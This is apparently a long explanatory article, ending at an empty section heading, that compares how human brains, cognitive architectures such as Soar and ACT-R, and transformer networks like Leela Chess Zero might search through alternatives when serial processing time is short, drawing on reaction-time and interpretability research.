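# Do brains and transformers search through alternatives when serial processing time is short?

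## What counts as searching through alternatives, and what is serial time?

Searching through alternatives means producing several candidate actions or answers, evaluating each, and choosing one by comparing the evaluations. Chess programs have chosen moves this way for decades, and researchers have long described human thinking in similar terms. Allen Newell and Herbert Simon, two founders of artificial intelligence, gave their 1975 Turing Award lecture, *Computer Science as Empirical Inquiry*, the subtitle *Symbols and Search*. In *Looking deeper into the algorithms underlying human planning*, Kuperwajs, Russek and colleagues (2026) still describe search through a tree of possible decisions as the primary computational framework for modelling how people plan.

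A serial step is an operation that cannot start until the previous one has finished, and serial time is the time available for such steps before an answer is due. A chess player with seven seconds on the clock has billions of neurons working at once, but neurons are slow. A large language model runs on fast chips, but it produces each word by passing numbers through a fixed stack of layers, one after the other. Both have a lot of machinery but few serial steps. Whether a person or a network can search in so few steps depends first on what counts as search.

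### Search and its substitutes

Training a neural network is itself a search through possible settings of its weights, but the finished network may or may not search for anything when it runs. *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues, 2019) classifies a system as an optimizer only if it searches internally through possible outputs, plans or strategies for those that score high on an objective it represents explicitly. A bottle cap holds water in very well, but it isn't an optimizer, because its designer did the searching. Similarly, a strong chess move does not show that the player compared it with other moves.

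A player can find a good move without search by recognition, which means using learned patterns to go from a situation to a response without evaluating alternatives. The psychologist Gary Klein, who studied firefighters and other experts at work, based his account of expertise on recognition. In *Intuition and deliberation in elite expertise*, Vidulich and Tsang (2026) quote his finding that "people with experience rarely engage in the process of choosing among several options", but they dispute it for elite chess. Recognition can also draw on the results of an earlier search. *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network* (Jenner, Kapur and colleagues, 2024) describes how the chess network Leela Chess Zero learned from the output of a tree search that an earlier model had run. In principle, a network trained this way could recognise a good move that originally took thousands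 of evaluations to find.

Look-ahead means working out the later consequences of an action, and it can follow just one course of action. A chess player who checks that a sacrifice leads to mate, and then plays it, has looked several moves ahead without comparing the sacrifice with any other move. Klein's model includes a step of this kind. *Assessing Military Professionals’ Endorsement of Decision-Making Assumptions* describes the expert in the model as recognising the situation and then imagining how one selected course of action will unfold. An expert who rejects that plan and evaluates another still does not count as searching, because they judge each plan against a standard of "good enough" rather than against the other plan.

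Jenner and colleagues report look-ahead along one line of play inside Leela, and they reserve the word "search" for comparing several lines, which they did not test. Current definitions of "planning" in language models are also closer to look-ahead than to search. Hanna and Ameisen (2026), in *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale*, require an internal representation of a coming word that causes the model to write that word later and shapes the text leading up to it. In their central example, a representation of "accountant" makes the model write "an" where it would otherwise write "a". Nainani, Watts and colleagues (2025), in *Detecting and Characterizing Planning in Language Models*, use a similar pair of criteria. A model could meet either definition by planning a single word without representing any alternatives.

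The remaining substitute, a parallel race, looks most like search from outside. Each available option drives its own process towards action, and the first process to reach a threshold determines the choice. No step examines the options in turn or compares their values. *Choosing fast and simply* (Monteiro, Vasconcelos and Kacelnik, 2020) tested this idea on starlings. The birds learned six symbols, each standing for a particular number of food pellets after a particular delay, and then saw the symbols singly or in pairs. Comparing two values on the spot should make the birds slower to respond to a pair than to a single symbol, whereas a race should make them faster, for a purely statistical reason. Suppose that either option alone triggers a peck after one second or three, with equal chance, so the average is two seconds. With both present, the peck comes after three seconds only when both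 processes are slow, which happens a quarter of the time, so the average drops to 1.5 seconds.

On average, the birds responded as fast or faster when they had a choice, and the speed-up was largest for the options they liked least, as the race model predicts. An earlier experiment, *Context-Dependent Preferences in Starlings*, found no significant difference in either direction. The evidence that choice speeds up responses is therefore weaker than the evidence that it doesn't slow them down, which comes from both experiments.

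### Thirty-nine positions, one at a time or all at once

Serial processing handles one item at a time, and parallel processing handles several together. In a small game, a player might have three possible moves, the opponent three replies to each, and the player three answers to each reply. The tree of possible moves then holds 3 + 9 + 27 = 39 positions beyond the starting position.

A serial searcher visits positions one by one. Suppose each visit takes 50 milliseconds, the usual setting for the basic recognise-and-act step in computer models of the mind, and includes scoring the position and keeping track of the best result so far. Thirty-nine visits then take 1.95 seconds.

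A parallel searcher with enough machinery to work on all positions at once needs about ten rounds. It generates the tree in three rounds, first the moves, then the replies, then the answers, because a reply depends on the move before it. It scores all 27 end positions in one round and spends the other six on comparisons. Finding the best of three answers takes two rounds, one to compare two of them and one to compare the winner with the third, and the searcher can do this for all nine groups of answers simultaneously. It then takes two rounds to find the opponent's most damaging reply to each move, and two more to pick the move with the best result against that reply. If a round also takes 50 milliseconds, the whole search takes half a second.

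With *b* options at each turn and a depth of *d* moves, the serial searcher makes *b* + *b*² + … + *b*^*d* visits. The parallel searcher needs *d* + 1 + *d*⌈log₂ *b*⌉ rounds, where ⌈log₂ *b*⌉ is log₂ *b* rounded up, the number of rounds in a knockout among *b* options.

The difference in time between serial and parallel search grows with the size of the tree. With 30 options per turn, roughly as in chess, a tree three moves deep has 27,930 positions, of which 27,000 are end positions. At 50 milliseconds per position, the serial searcher needs about 23 minutes. The parallel searcher needs only 19 rounds, or just under a second, but it has to hold and score 27,000 boards at once. If it had room for only a thousand, it would have to score them in 27 batches, which would make it partly serial. Searching one move deeper raises the number of end positions to 810,000. This adds only six rounds to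 the parallel search if it can score all of them at once, but the serial search then takes nearly twelve hours. Any practical searcher therefore prunes, leaving most branches unexamined.

### What happens in one pass of a transformer

The transformer is the type of neural network behind today's large language models. It takes in text as tokens, each a word or a piece of a word, turns every token into a long list of numbers, and passes the lists through its layers. In each layer, a mechanism called attention moves information between positions in the text, so the list for "it" can include information from the noun that "it" refers to. In a language model, each position can receive information only from itself and earlier positions. A small network inside the layer then updates the list at each position separately.

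All positions in a layer can be computed at the same time, but each layer can start only after the one below has finished. The network's serial depth is the number of serial steps on the longest path from input to output. Adding layers increases serial depth, while widening a layer mostly adds parallel work.

A forward pass is one run of the network from input to output. In a language model, it ends with a score for every token in the vocabulary. A formula called softmax converts these scores into probabilities by giving token *i*, with score *z*ᵢ, a probability of e^*z*ᵢ divided by the sum of e^*z* over all tokens. If only three tokens existed, with scores of 2, 1 and 0, their probabilities would be about 67%, 24% and 9%. Sampling draws one token at random according to these probabilities. A program then adds that token to the text and runs the network again. In a chain of thought, a model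 writes out its reasoning as tokens before it answers, and each token becomes input to later passes, so a hundred tokens of reasoning add a hundred sequential passes.

Some chess networks have the same design. The version of Leela that Jenner and colleagues studied treats each of the 64 squares as a token, has 15 layers, and ends with a probability for every legal move. The most probable move is usually chosen. Evidence of search has to come from the computation that produces these probabilities, because a network that had only learned which moves tend to be good in positions that look a certain way would produce the same kind of list.

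Researchers can study that computation with two techniques. One is a probe, a small classifier trained to read one piece of information, such as a later move, from a network's internal activity. To check that the probe has not learned to solve the problem by itself, researchers train another on a control, such as a copy of the network with random weights. In puzzles that Leela solved, Jenner and colleagues' probe identified the best move two turns ahead with 92% accuracy, compared with 15% for probes trained on a random-weight copy.

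Activation patching replaces part of a network's internal activity on one input with the corresponding activity from a different input, such as the same chess position with one piece removed. If the output changes a lot, the replaced part carried information that the output depended on.

### The four tests

A brain or a network searches over alternatives to the extent that it meets four conditions:

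1. It represents several alternatives.
2. Each alternative has its own evaluation.
3. The comparison of those evaluations causally affects the choice.
4. Time, depth or error grows with the number or length of the alternatives.

| | Several alternatives? | An evaluation for each? | Does comparison affect the choice? | What grows? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Search | Yes | Yes | Yes | Time if serial, depth if parallel, error if both are fixed |
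| Recognition | Not needed | No | No | Nothing by necessity |
| Look-ahead along one line | One is enough | Only for that line | No | Time or depth with length, not with number |
| Parallel race | Yes | Each has its own speed | No, the first to finish wins | Time stays level or falls as options are added |

If search did not require several alternatives, looking ahead along one line would count. *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (Bush, Chung and colleagues, 2025) says that an agent plans if it forms plans, evaluates them by predicting their consequences, and acts under their influence. This is close to the first three conditions, but an agent that formed and checked only one plan could satisfy it. *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks* (Cruz, 2025) reports evidence that Leela considers several move sequences. This evidence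 concerns the number of alternatives and leaves open how the network weighs them.

Separate evaluations matter because a system can represent options without working out how good each one is. A chess network, for example, has to encode every legal move in some form just to give each one a probability. An evaluation, in the sense meant here, depends on what the option leads to. If a change on the board spoils one line of play but not another, the value of the spoiled line should fall and the value of the other should stay the same.

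The causal condition excludes information that a system contains but doesn't use. Hanna and Ameisen describe a model that always outputs 0, 2, 4, 6 and so on. A probe could probably read many future tokens from its activity, though the task requires no planning. Even when a network does compute with information about alternatives, that computation may not determine its choice. The full title of *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior* (2025) states that learned priors, the preferences a network has picked up in training, override look-ahead in a chess network. Patching and similar interventions therefore provide stronger evidence than probes, and the strongest evidence is an intervention that changes the choice by shifting the value of one alternative.

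Growth is needed because comparing more alternatives, or longer ones, has to take more time or computation. *Optimizing the depth and the direction of prospective planning using information values* (Sezener, Dezfouli and Keramati, 2019) models planning as a tradeoff in which expanding a mental search tree further in the right directions makes plans more accurate but decisions slower.

The way response time grows with the number of items also helps to tell serial from parallel search. *Distinguishing between parallel and serial processing in visual attention from neurobiological data* (Li, Kadohisa and colleagues, 2020) lays out the classic reasoning for experiments in which people look for a target among *N* items. If people scan one item at a time, they must check all *N* before reporting that the target is absent, so each extra item adds the time needed to scan one item. When the target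 is present, they find it after checking (*N* + 1)/2 items on average, so each extra item adds half as much time.

*A Note on Drawing Conclusions in the Study of Visual Search* (Townsend, 2016) explains that parallel processing can also produce such straight-line increases, which psychologists long took as proof of serial scanning. For example, if six items would each take 50 milliseconds alone but have to share a fixed processing capacity, a parallel system works on all six at a sixth of the normal speed and finishes them together after 300 milliseconds. A serial system finishes its last item at the same time. Flat times are more informative because no reasonable serial process can handle more items in the same time, although *35+ years of the additional singleton task* notes that a quick scan through small groups of items can also look flat.

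When a problem requires more search, people sometimes make more errors rather than take longer. Amir, Tyomkin and Hart (2022), in *Adaptive search space pruning in complex strategic problems*, asked 915 people to find a winning move in a game won by getting several in a row, and let them try out moves on a practice board first. A standard search algorithm would have to visit 49 positions on the easiest board and 97,098 on the hardest. People tried only 21 to 40 moves regardless of the board and took no longer on the hard ones, but their success rate fell by a factor of two to three.

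A transformer is similarly limited within one forward pass, because it has a fixed number of layers and cannot take extra steps on a hard problem. Growth in the work of searching can then show up only as computation that reaches into later layers or as more mistakes. Mistakes alone are weak evidence of search, since a system that only recognises patterns will also make more of them as positions become harder or less familiar.

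## How many serial steps can a brain take in a second?

The number of layers in a transformer fixes the number of serial steps in each forward pass. A brain has no fixed number, but a neuron needs milliseconds to respond to its inputs, which limits how many neurons can act one after another before an answer is due. In the 1980s, several researchers based an argument about how the mind works on this limit. Fodor and Pylyshyn, in *Connectionism and Cognitive Architecture*, trace the argument to a 1982 paper by Jerome Feldman and Dana Ballard.

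### The 100-step argument

*Computing with Structured Connectionist Networks* (Feldman, Fanty and colleagues, 1987) estimates that the brain has time for about a hundred serial steps when it names a picture or decides whether a sound is an English noun. People do these tasks in about half a second, and a neuron takes a few milliseconds for each basic computation. At five milliseconds per step, that allows a hundred steps. The best AI programs of the time needed millions of steps for the same tasks and were far less general, so the brain must work differently from those programs.

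Feldman (1984), in *Computational Constraints from Biology*, had already called the small number of sequential steps the most obvious constraint that biology places on theories of thinking. Rumelhart, in *The Architecture of Mind*, applied this constraint to connectionism, which models the mind as a network of simple units resembling neurons. He argued that connectionist explanations of perception, memory retrieval or sentence comprehension should need no more than about a hundred elementary steps in sequence. Since these tasks involve many constraints at once, he concluded that the brain must use very large numbers of units in parallel.

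The figure of 100 is rough. Rumelhart allowed a second for the hundred steps, twice as long as Feldman and colleagues did. Fodor and Pylyshyn put the firing time of a neuron at tens of milliseconds, and at 20 milliseconds only 50 steps fit into a second. Ron Mallon, in lecture notes on the argument, gives a range of 100 to 1,000. This spread hardly matters when comparing the brain with a program that takes millions of steps, but it matters a lot for a search through a few dozen positions.

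Mallon also objects that the number of steps depends on what counts as one. Clicking "print" on a computer is a single step for the user, but the machine then has to print every letter. A hundred neural steps might carry out dozens of mental operations or just one. Fodor and Pylyshyn, who defended the view that the mind manipulates symbols by rules, made a related reply. Chater and Oaksford quote them as writing that the constraint rules out only an "absurd" hypothesis about how the brain implements a cognitive architecture, the basic machinery on which mental programs run. The limit on the neurons' time does not alone reveal which program they carry out.

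Parallel processing makes the argument an even weaker guide to search. Mallon points out that a symbol-processing system could also perform many operations at once. By the earlier formula for parallel search, a search seven moves deep with 30 options per turn needs 43 rounds. If each round took one neural step, the search would fit within the limit of a hundred steps. But the searcher would have to score about 22 billion end positions at once, and if it searched one move deeper, there would be more end positions than the roughly 100 billion neurons in the human brain.

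Feldman and colleagues apply the same reasoning to vision. The eye sends signals from more than a million cells, so a method that used a separate unit for every line joining two points on the retina would need around a trillion units. The brain can keep a computation short by running many units in parallel, but it can't run that many.

Feldman and colleagues also describe how a wide network can settle on one of several alternatives without examining them in turn. Their network for resolving ambiguous words has one unit for "ball" as a sphere and another for "ball" as a dance. Units that fit together raise each other's activity, and rival units suppress each other. Given "Bob threw a ball", the network settles on the sphere. Adding "for charity" strengthens the dance unit until it suppresses the sphere unit. This is closer to recognition than to search, because a unit's activity reflects how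 well a meaning fits the words, not what would follow from choosing it.

### Timing recognition and memory

Reaction times include the time needed to move a hand, so they overstate how long a decision takes. In *Speed of processing in the human visual system*, Thorpe, Fize and Marlot (1996) avoided this problem by recording electrical activity from the scalp. They showed participants photographs they had never seen before for 20 milliseconds each and asked them to respond only if the picture contained an animal. Participants were right 94% of the time, with a median reaction time of 445 milliseconds. But activity at the front of the head began to differ between pictures with and without an animal about 150 milliseconds after the flash.

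After about 150 milliseconds, or about 15 neural steps of ten milliseconds each, the brain had done enough visual processing to tell the two kinds of picture apart. Fabre-Thorpe, Delorme and colleagues (2001), in *A limit to the speed of processing in ultra-rapid visual categorization*, then trained people on a set of photographs for three weeks. The training did not speed up processing, and people categorised completely new scenes as quickly as the familiar ones. The researchers infer that the visual system goes through a number of stages that it cannot compress.

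Treves, Rolls and Simmen (1997) analysed a model of a memory network with realistic connections between neurons in the same layer. Their results suggest that such fast recognition need not rule out recurrence, in which neurons feed activity back to one another. If they are right, the visual system could do more computation in 150 milliseconds than a single pass through its stages would allow.

The animal task has only two answers and doesn't require going through a list. *High-Speed Scanning in Human Memory* (Sternberg, 1966) tested how response time changes as a memorized list grows. Participants saw one to six digits, one at a time, and two seconds later a test digit. They pulled one lever if the test digit had been in the series and another if it had not. Each extra digit in memory added 37.9 milliseconds to the average response time, on top of a fixed 397 milliseconds for everything else.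 In a second experiment, each participant kept the same one, two or four digits in mind for a whole block of trials, and each extra digit added 38.3 milliseconds.

Sternberg concluded that people compare the test digit with the remembered digits one by one, at 25 to 30 a second, about four times as fast as they can silently say digits. He also concluded that they always go through the whole list, because response times for "yes" and "no" rose at about the same rate as the list got longer. If people stopped at a match, the times for "yes" would rise half as steeply as those for "no", as in the visual search described earlier.

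A serial step in memory can take much longer when the task changes. Sternberg (1967), in *Retrieval of contextual information from memory*, found a rate of only about four items a second when people had to name the item that came *after* the test item in a short list. That is about 250 milliseconds per item, more than six times as long as a simple check for a match. *Effect of a simple experimental control* (Corbin and Marquer, 2008) cites a range of 35 to 45 milliseconds per item for the match check, from Sternberg's later work.

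Sternberg knew that parallel comparisons could also take longer with more items, because the response has to wait for the slowest comparison. He calculated the largest increase this could cause if the comparison times were independent, and his participants' times rose more steeply. But Townsend (1990), in *Serial vs. Parallel Processing*, replies that this excludes only parallel systems in which each item is processed at full speed however many there are. Parallel systems that share a fixed capacity, as in the six-item example earlier, remain possible, so the line is mainly evidence that capacity is limited.

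Townsend recommends other tests. In one, every item in the display is a target, so finding any one of them is enough. Extra targets do not help a serial process, since it stops after the first item. Most parallel processes become faster with more targets, because the fastest of several finishing times tends to be shorter when there are more of them. Another test compares accuracy when five items are shown together for 200 milliseconds and when each is shown alone for 200 milliseconds. A parallel process should be equally accurate in both conditions, but a serial process should make more errors when the items appear together, because it would have only about 40 milliseconds for each.

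Both tests mostly favoured parallel processing, but they used visual displays, so they do not directly settle how people scan memory. Emory University's *Scanning Short-Term Memory* reports that Sternberg reviewed the memory evidence again in 2016 and still considered a serial, exhaustive scan the best explanation.

Townsend infers from pattern-matching experiments that people seem able to process simple patterns in parallel but appear to have to process complex ones serially. A chess position is a complex pattern, and evaluating one takes more than checking whether it matches another. The rate of 25 to 30 digits a second is therefore probably too high for a searcher that has to evaluate each item.

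### Choosing between responses

Sternberg's participants always chose between two levers, no matter how many digits they remembered. Choice time also grows with the number of possible responses, as when each light in a row has its own key. According to Hick's law, the average time for *n* equally likely options is *a* + *b* log₂ *n*, where *a* is a fixed time and *b* is the time added by each doubling of *n*. Going from two options to four therefore adds as much time as going from four to eight.

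The logarithm measures information in bits. One bit is the information in a choice between two equally likely options, so a choice among eight carries three bits. *The Unbearable Slowness of Being* (Zheng and Meister, 2024) puts the rate in such experiments at about five bits a second. If each additional bit takes the average time, every doubling of the options adds about 200 milliseconds.

This pattern resembles the knockout comparison in a parallel search, where eight options take three rounds and sixteen take four. But in these experiments the light indicates the right key, so people don't have to work out which one is best. Choice time can therefore grow with the number of options even when people do not evaluate any of them.

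When two signals arrive close together and each needs its own response, the second response comes later than it would have alone. Psychologists call this delay the psychological refractory period, and a common explanation is that some central stage of processing handles one decision at a time. If this stage took 200 milliseconds per decision and the second signal reached it 50 milliseconds after the first, the second decision would have to wait 150 milliseconds.

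Zheng and Meister cite the refractory period as evidence that central processing is strictly serial. It is good evidence that the brain makes two decisions one after the other, but the brain could still compare the options within each decision in parallel. The starlings described earlier responded no more slowly to a pair of symbols than to a single one, although birds pecking for food may not be a good guide to how people weigh up plans.

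### Ten bits per second

Zheng and Meister claim that human behaviour as a whole runs at about ten bits a second, while the senses take in around a billion. They count how many different things a person could have done in a given time, ignoring differences that do not matter for the task, and express this count in bits.

An advanced typist produces two words a second, or about ten characters. English is so predictable that each character carries only about one bit, so the typist produces about ten bits a second. In The Transmitter's *Explaining ‘the largest unexplained number in brain science’*, Meister describes the same result as a choice among roughly a thousand strings of letters the typist could produce in the next second.

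Competitive games give similar figures. In blindfolded speedcubing, a competitor studies a scrambled Rubik's cube and then solves it without looking. The cube has about 2⁶⁵ arrangements, and a record holder took one in in about 5.5 seconds, or 11.8 bits a second. A shuffled deck of cards has about 2²²⁶ possible orders, and a memory champion studied one for 12.74 seconds and later recalled it, which is nearly 18 bits a second. The record holder at memorising binary digits managed about five bits a second.

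Zheng and Meister argue that fingers and speech are not the bottleneck, because the speedcuber spends about as long looking as moving, and the rate for looking alone is close to the rate for typing. But their table also gives 28 to 45 bits a second for reading and 30 to 50 for recognising objects, so ten bits a second is a rough middle value. A factor of five is small compared with the hundred-million-fold gap they want to explain, but it would be a large error in a count of mental steps.

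Zheng and Meister also consider the objection that a great deal of information enters the brain unconsciously. They use the example of an experiment in which kittens grew up surrounded by vertical stripes, which narrowed the range of orientations they saw from 180 degrees to about 40. They calculate that even if the kittens' visual systems had adapted perfectly, they would have learned only about two bits. This calculation covers how much the brain learns from its surroundings but not how much it computes along the way, since an unconscious comparison of options could influence a choice without leaving any lasting memory.

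We cannot use a rate measured from behaviour to count the steps that produced the behaviour. Choosing one of 30 equally likely chess moves conveys about 4.9 bits, whether the player recognised the move at a glance or compared thousands of positions first.

Zheng and Meister ask why people can think about only one thing at a time. In chess, they write, a player who could evaluate many lines of play at once would have a powerful advantage, yet even grandmasters consider possible moves one by one. They reject the explanation that neurons are too noisy or too weak, because a single neuron in the cortex can transmit about ten bits a second, as much as the whole person does.

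One explanation they discuss is that human thought may have inherited its design from early nervous systems, which steered animals towards food. An animal can be in only one place, so it needs to follow only one path. They acknowledge that this doesn't explain how the brain's wiring enforces the design. Their evidence concerns the moves that a player deliberately thinks about, so the brain may still use parallel processing to decide which moves come to mind.

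### One second in four units

The table includes two units besides neural steps and memory scans. A cognitive cycle is the 50-millisecond recognise-and-act step mentioned earlier, and a theta cycle is one period of a rhythm in the hippocampus, a brain region involved in memory and navigation. The last column shows how long it would take to visit the 39 positions of the small game described earlier, at one unit per visit.

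| Unit | Approximate length | Number in one second | Time for 39 positions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neural step | 10 ms | 100 | 0.4 seconds |
| Memory scan | 38 ms | 26 | 1.5 seconds |
| Cognitive cycle | 50 ms | 20 | 2 seconds |
| Theta cycle | 125 ms | 8 | 4.9 seconds |

The rows measure different things. A neural step is a rough figure for how fast cells respond, while a memory scan is the extra time per digit in an experiment and may not be a serial step at all. Modellers chose the length of a cognitive cycle, and the theta figure comes from rats as they ran. A single memory scan presumably involves several neural steps, so the counts cannot be added or used interchangeably.

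Only the neural step is short enough for a serial searcher to visit all 39 positions in one second, but it is also the least plausible length for a visit. Just telling whether a photograph contains an animal takes up to 15 neural steps. If evaluating a position took that long, a serial searcher would evaluate six positions in a second and need almost six seconds for all 39.

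## How do cognitive architectures fit a choice into their time budget?

A cognitive architecture is a fixed program meant to reproduce what people do, and how long they take, across many tasks. Researchers add knowledge for each task, such as the rules of a puzzle, but keep the memory systems and the basic cycle the same. If each cycle stands for a set amount of human time, researchers can predict how long a choice will take by counting cycles. In *Introduction to the Soar Cognitive Architecture*, Laird (2022) calls Soar and ACT-R the two oldest and most widely used architectures. Researchers use Soar mainly to build AI agents and ACT-R mainly to model human behaviour.

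### Newell's time scales

In *Unified Theories of Cognition* (1990), Newell, who helped create Soar, arranged mental processes by how long they take. A neuron takes about 1 millisecond to operate, a small neural circuit 10 milliseconds, a deliberate act 100 milliseconds, and a simple operation made up of several such acts 1 second. Each level is roughly ten times slower than the one below because each of its steps consists of several faster ones.

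A deliberate choice takes at least about 100 milliseconds. A circuit can match a pattern or fetch a memory in 10 milliseconds, but a choice needs several of these steps to identify the options, fetch knowledge about them and pick one. A choice this fast relies on stored knowledge. Working out what would follow from an option takes several deliberate acts, so it takes a second or more.

### One decision in Soar

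Soar chooses between operators, which are actions such as adding two numbers or moving a robot into the next room. Suppose a robot in a room with three doors has to get to the kitchen. Soar first reads the robot's sensors. Rules then propose one operator for each door, and other rules create preferences, for example that the left door is better than the right one or that the middle door is ruled out. All the rules that match the situation fire in parallel, in waves, until no more can fire. A fixed procedure then uses the preferences to select an operator, and further rules carry it out.

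If the preferences single out one door, the choice takes one cycle, however many doors there are. Soar compares the doors using preferences already in its rules, without working out where each door leads, so the choice is closer to recognition than to search. Soar can also choose at random if its rules mark several operators as equally good. The example program in the Soar manual, which has to stack three blocks into a tower, begins by proposing six moves and picking one at random.

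If the robot has no rules for comparing the doors, it reaches a tie, one kind of impasse. Soar then creates a substate, a separate workspace where it runs the same decision cycle to break the tie. Soar's *Part V*, a tutorial on planning and learning, explains the usual method, in which a special operator evaluates one door at a time. No rule can complete this evaluation directly, so Soar reaches a second impasse and opens another substate. There it copies the current situation, makes the move on the copy and scores the result, perhaps by the remaining distance to the kitchen. Soar turns the scores into preferences and selects a door as soon as they favour one. If a door leads straight into the kitchen, Soar can choose it before evaluating the others.

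This process passes all four tests for search because Soar represents several doors, evaluates each by what lies behind it, chooses by comparing the evaluations, and takes more time for every extra door.

Going by the tutorial's steps, Soar takes one cycle to reach the tie and then three for each door: one to select the evaluation, one to reach the second impasse and one to select the move on the copy. A final cycle selects the winning door. Three doors take 11 cycles, or 550 milliseconds at 50 milliseconds per cycle, and *n* doors take 3*n* + 2 cycles. If the first door leads to the kitchen, Soar needs only five cycles.

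Deeper search soon becomes slow. The small game described earlier has 39 positions to visit and 13 points where a player must choose. At three cycles per position and one for the tie at each choice point, Soar would need at least 130 cycles, or 6.5 seconds. This is more than three times the earlier estimate of 1.95 seconds, which allowed one cycle per position.

Soar does not have to finish a comparison it has started. Laird explains that rules in a substate can track the time and make a rough or even random choice when time is short. A change in the environment can also settle the choice. If Soar were choosing among three doors and someone locked two of them, the rules that had proposed those two would no longer match, and Soar would select the third.

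### How Soar stores the result

Soar can save a substate's result as a new rule, which is called chunking. It traces the result back through the rules that produced it to find which features of the original situation they depended on. These features become the new rule's conditions, and the result becomes its action. The next time the robot is in the same situation, the new rule fires along with all the others and there is no tie, so the choice takes one cycle of recognition instead of 11 cycles of search.

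Chunking also stores mistakes. The Soar tutorial demonstrates this with a puzzle in which three missionaries and three cannibals have to cross a river, and the cannibals may never outnumber the missionaries on either bank. Scoring each position by how many people are already across helps Soar find a solution much faster. But with chunking turned on, the same score makes performance worse, because it is only a rule of thumb and Soar turns its errors into permanent rules. The quality of a fast response that came from search therefore depends on the evaluations that the search used.

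### One decision in ACT-R

ACT-R tracks the current situation in a small set of buffers, such as one for the goal and one for what it has just retrieved from memory. According to the *ACT-R 6.0 Tutorial*, each buffer holds one chunk at a time. In ACT-R, a chunk is a unit of information rather than a learned rule.

ACT-R checks its rules against the buffers in parallel. Several may match, but only one fires in each cycle of about 50 milliseconds. Laird (2022), in *An Analysis and Comparison of ACT-R and Soar*, explains that the choice depends on how well each rule matches and on its utility, a number ACT-R learns from past rewards. ACT-R also adds random noise, so the rule with the highest utility does not always fire.

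ACT-R can choose among three doors in a single cycle if it has one rule for each door. This is recognition, like a choice from Soar's stored preferences, because a rule's utility reflects how well the rule worked in the past, not what is behind the door today.

The choice takes longer if ACT-R has to recall something about each door, such as how far it is from the kitchen. It can retrieve only one chunk at a time, and each retrieval needs one rule to request the chunk and another to use it. The second rule can also compare the new distance with the shortest one so far. Three doors then take six rules, and acting on the result takes a seventh. The seven rules take 350 milliseconds in total, not counting the time for the retrievals.

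*From Cognitive Architectures to Language Agents* (2026) notes that retrieval time depends on the chunk's activation. Activation is higher for chunks that ACT-R has used often or recently and for those linked to the current situation. The standard formula is *T* = *F*e^−*A*, where *T* is the retrieval time, *A* is the activation and *F* is a constant that the modeller sets. If *F* is one second, a chunk with an activation of 1 takes about 370 milliseconds to retrieve, and one with an activation of 1.6 takes about 200. With three retrievals of 200 milliseconds each, the whole choice takes 950 milliseconds.

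| How the architecture chooses among three options | Cycles | Time at 50 ms per cycle |
|---|---|---|
| Soar, from stored preferences | 1 | 50 ms |
| Soar, by looking one move ahead | 11 | 550 ms |
| ACT-R, from the utilities of its rules | 1 | 50 ms |
| ACT-R, by recalling a value for each option | 7 | 350 ms plus three retrievals |

ACT-R also becomes faster with practice by merging two rules that fire in sequence into one and leaving out any retrieval between them. The merged rule starts with a low utility, so ACT-R has to learn it several times before it replaces the original pair. Soar can use a new rule immediately, but Laird reports that researchers who tried to match human learning closely had to modify Soar so that it needed repetition too.

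### Where the 50 milliseconds come from

The length of a cycle is an assumption about people and doesn't come from the programs. Soar's software runs hundreds to thousands of times faster than Newell's time scales. Laird writes that empirical evidence supports a cycle of around 50 milliseconds for real-time behaviour, but he doesn't cite a study. He also matches the same cycle to Newell's deliberate act, which takes about 100 milliseconds. At that length, Soar's three-way comparison would take 1.1 seconds, twice as long as with a 50-millisecond cycle.

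An earlier estimate was less exact. *The Psychology of Human-Computer Interaction* (1983), by Stuart Card, Thomas Moran and Newell, used experiments including studies of memory scanning and silent counting to estimate that a mental cycle takes 70 milliseconds, with a range of 25 to 170. Eleven cycles would then take about 0.3 to 1.9 seconds. That range is too wide to tell whether a person with one second to choose has time to compare three options in this way.

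The 50-millisecond cycle also fits some classic response times poorly without further assumptions. In Sternberg's experiments, each extra digit in memory added only 38 milliseconds to the response time, so people cannot have been using a full cycle for each digit. ACT-R can explain this by checking all the digits in a single retrieval, without scanning through a list. The current situation spreads a fixed amount of activation among the digits, so each receives less when there are more of them, and the retrieval slows down. This resembles the parallel systems with shared capacity that Townsend described.

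Choosing between keys raises the opposite problem. An ACT-R model with one rule for each key fires a single rule however many keys there are, so its choice time should stay the same. But people take longer each time the number of options doubles. Card, Moran and Newell put the increase at about 150 milliseconds, the length of three cycles. This is somewhat less than the 200 milliseconds implied by a rate of five bits a second. A modeller has to add retrievals or extra rules to account for the added time.

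### The standard model of the mind

In *A Standard Model of the Mind* (2017), John Laird, Christian Lebiere and Paul Rosenbloom described what they saw as a consensus among cognitive architectures. Perception, movement and the long-term memories run in parallel and communicate through working memory, which holds the current situation. Each cycle selects a single action, and memory for facts returns one item at a time. The model has no separate module for planning, so a plan must come from a sequence of cycles. If this is right, people need to run cycles one after another to compare actions by their consequences.

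Researchers have since renamed it the Common Model of Cognition, and Laird's later diagram adds a feedback link from movement to working memory. He still describes one action per cycle of about 50 milliseconds, but notes that researchers disagree about what that action consists of. In ACT-R it is one rule, while in Soar it is an operator that many rules propose, evaluate and apply. The two architectures therefore share a cycle length but differ in how much computation fits into it.

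*Towards a Comprehensive Standard Model of Human-like Minds* (2017) raises a similar concern, arguing that the comparison with the standard model in physics fails, partly because there is no agreed level of detail for describing a mind. Bello and Bringsjord, in *Two Problems Afflicting the Search for a Standard Model of the Mind*, question whether the evidence for convergence meets a high enough standard. Their doubt is reasonable because Laird says Newell's work inspired the model. Architectures with shared ancestors may agree because of their history rather than because each team discovered the same fact about the brain.

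### EPIC's dissent

In EPIC, an architecture that David Meyer and David Kieras developed in the 1990s, every rule that matches can fire in the same cycle. If EPIC had a rule for each of three doors, it could evaluate all three in one cycle and compare the results in the next.

Meyer and Kieras explain the psychological refractory period, the delay in the second of two quick responses, without a central stage that forces people to decide one thing at a time. In their account, people delay the second response because of their strategy, for example when they have been told to answer the first signal first, or because both tasks need the same eyes or hands.

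Byrne and Anderson (2001), in *Serial Modules in Parallel*, combined ACT-R with modules for perception and movement like those in EPIC. The modules run in parallel, but each one, including the module for thought, essentially does one thing at a time.

After enough practice, people in some experiments perform two tasks together almost as quickly as either one alone. ACT-R can reproduce these results fairly well, even though they might seem to favour EPIC. If practice has reduced each task to a single rule, the two tasks can delay each other by at most one 50-millisecond cycle at the central stage, and often there is no delay because the tasks use that stage at different times. A delay this small is hard to detect, so the results do not rule out a central bottleneck.

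### One response time, two explanations

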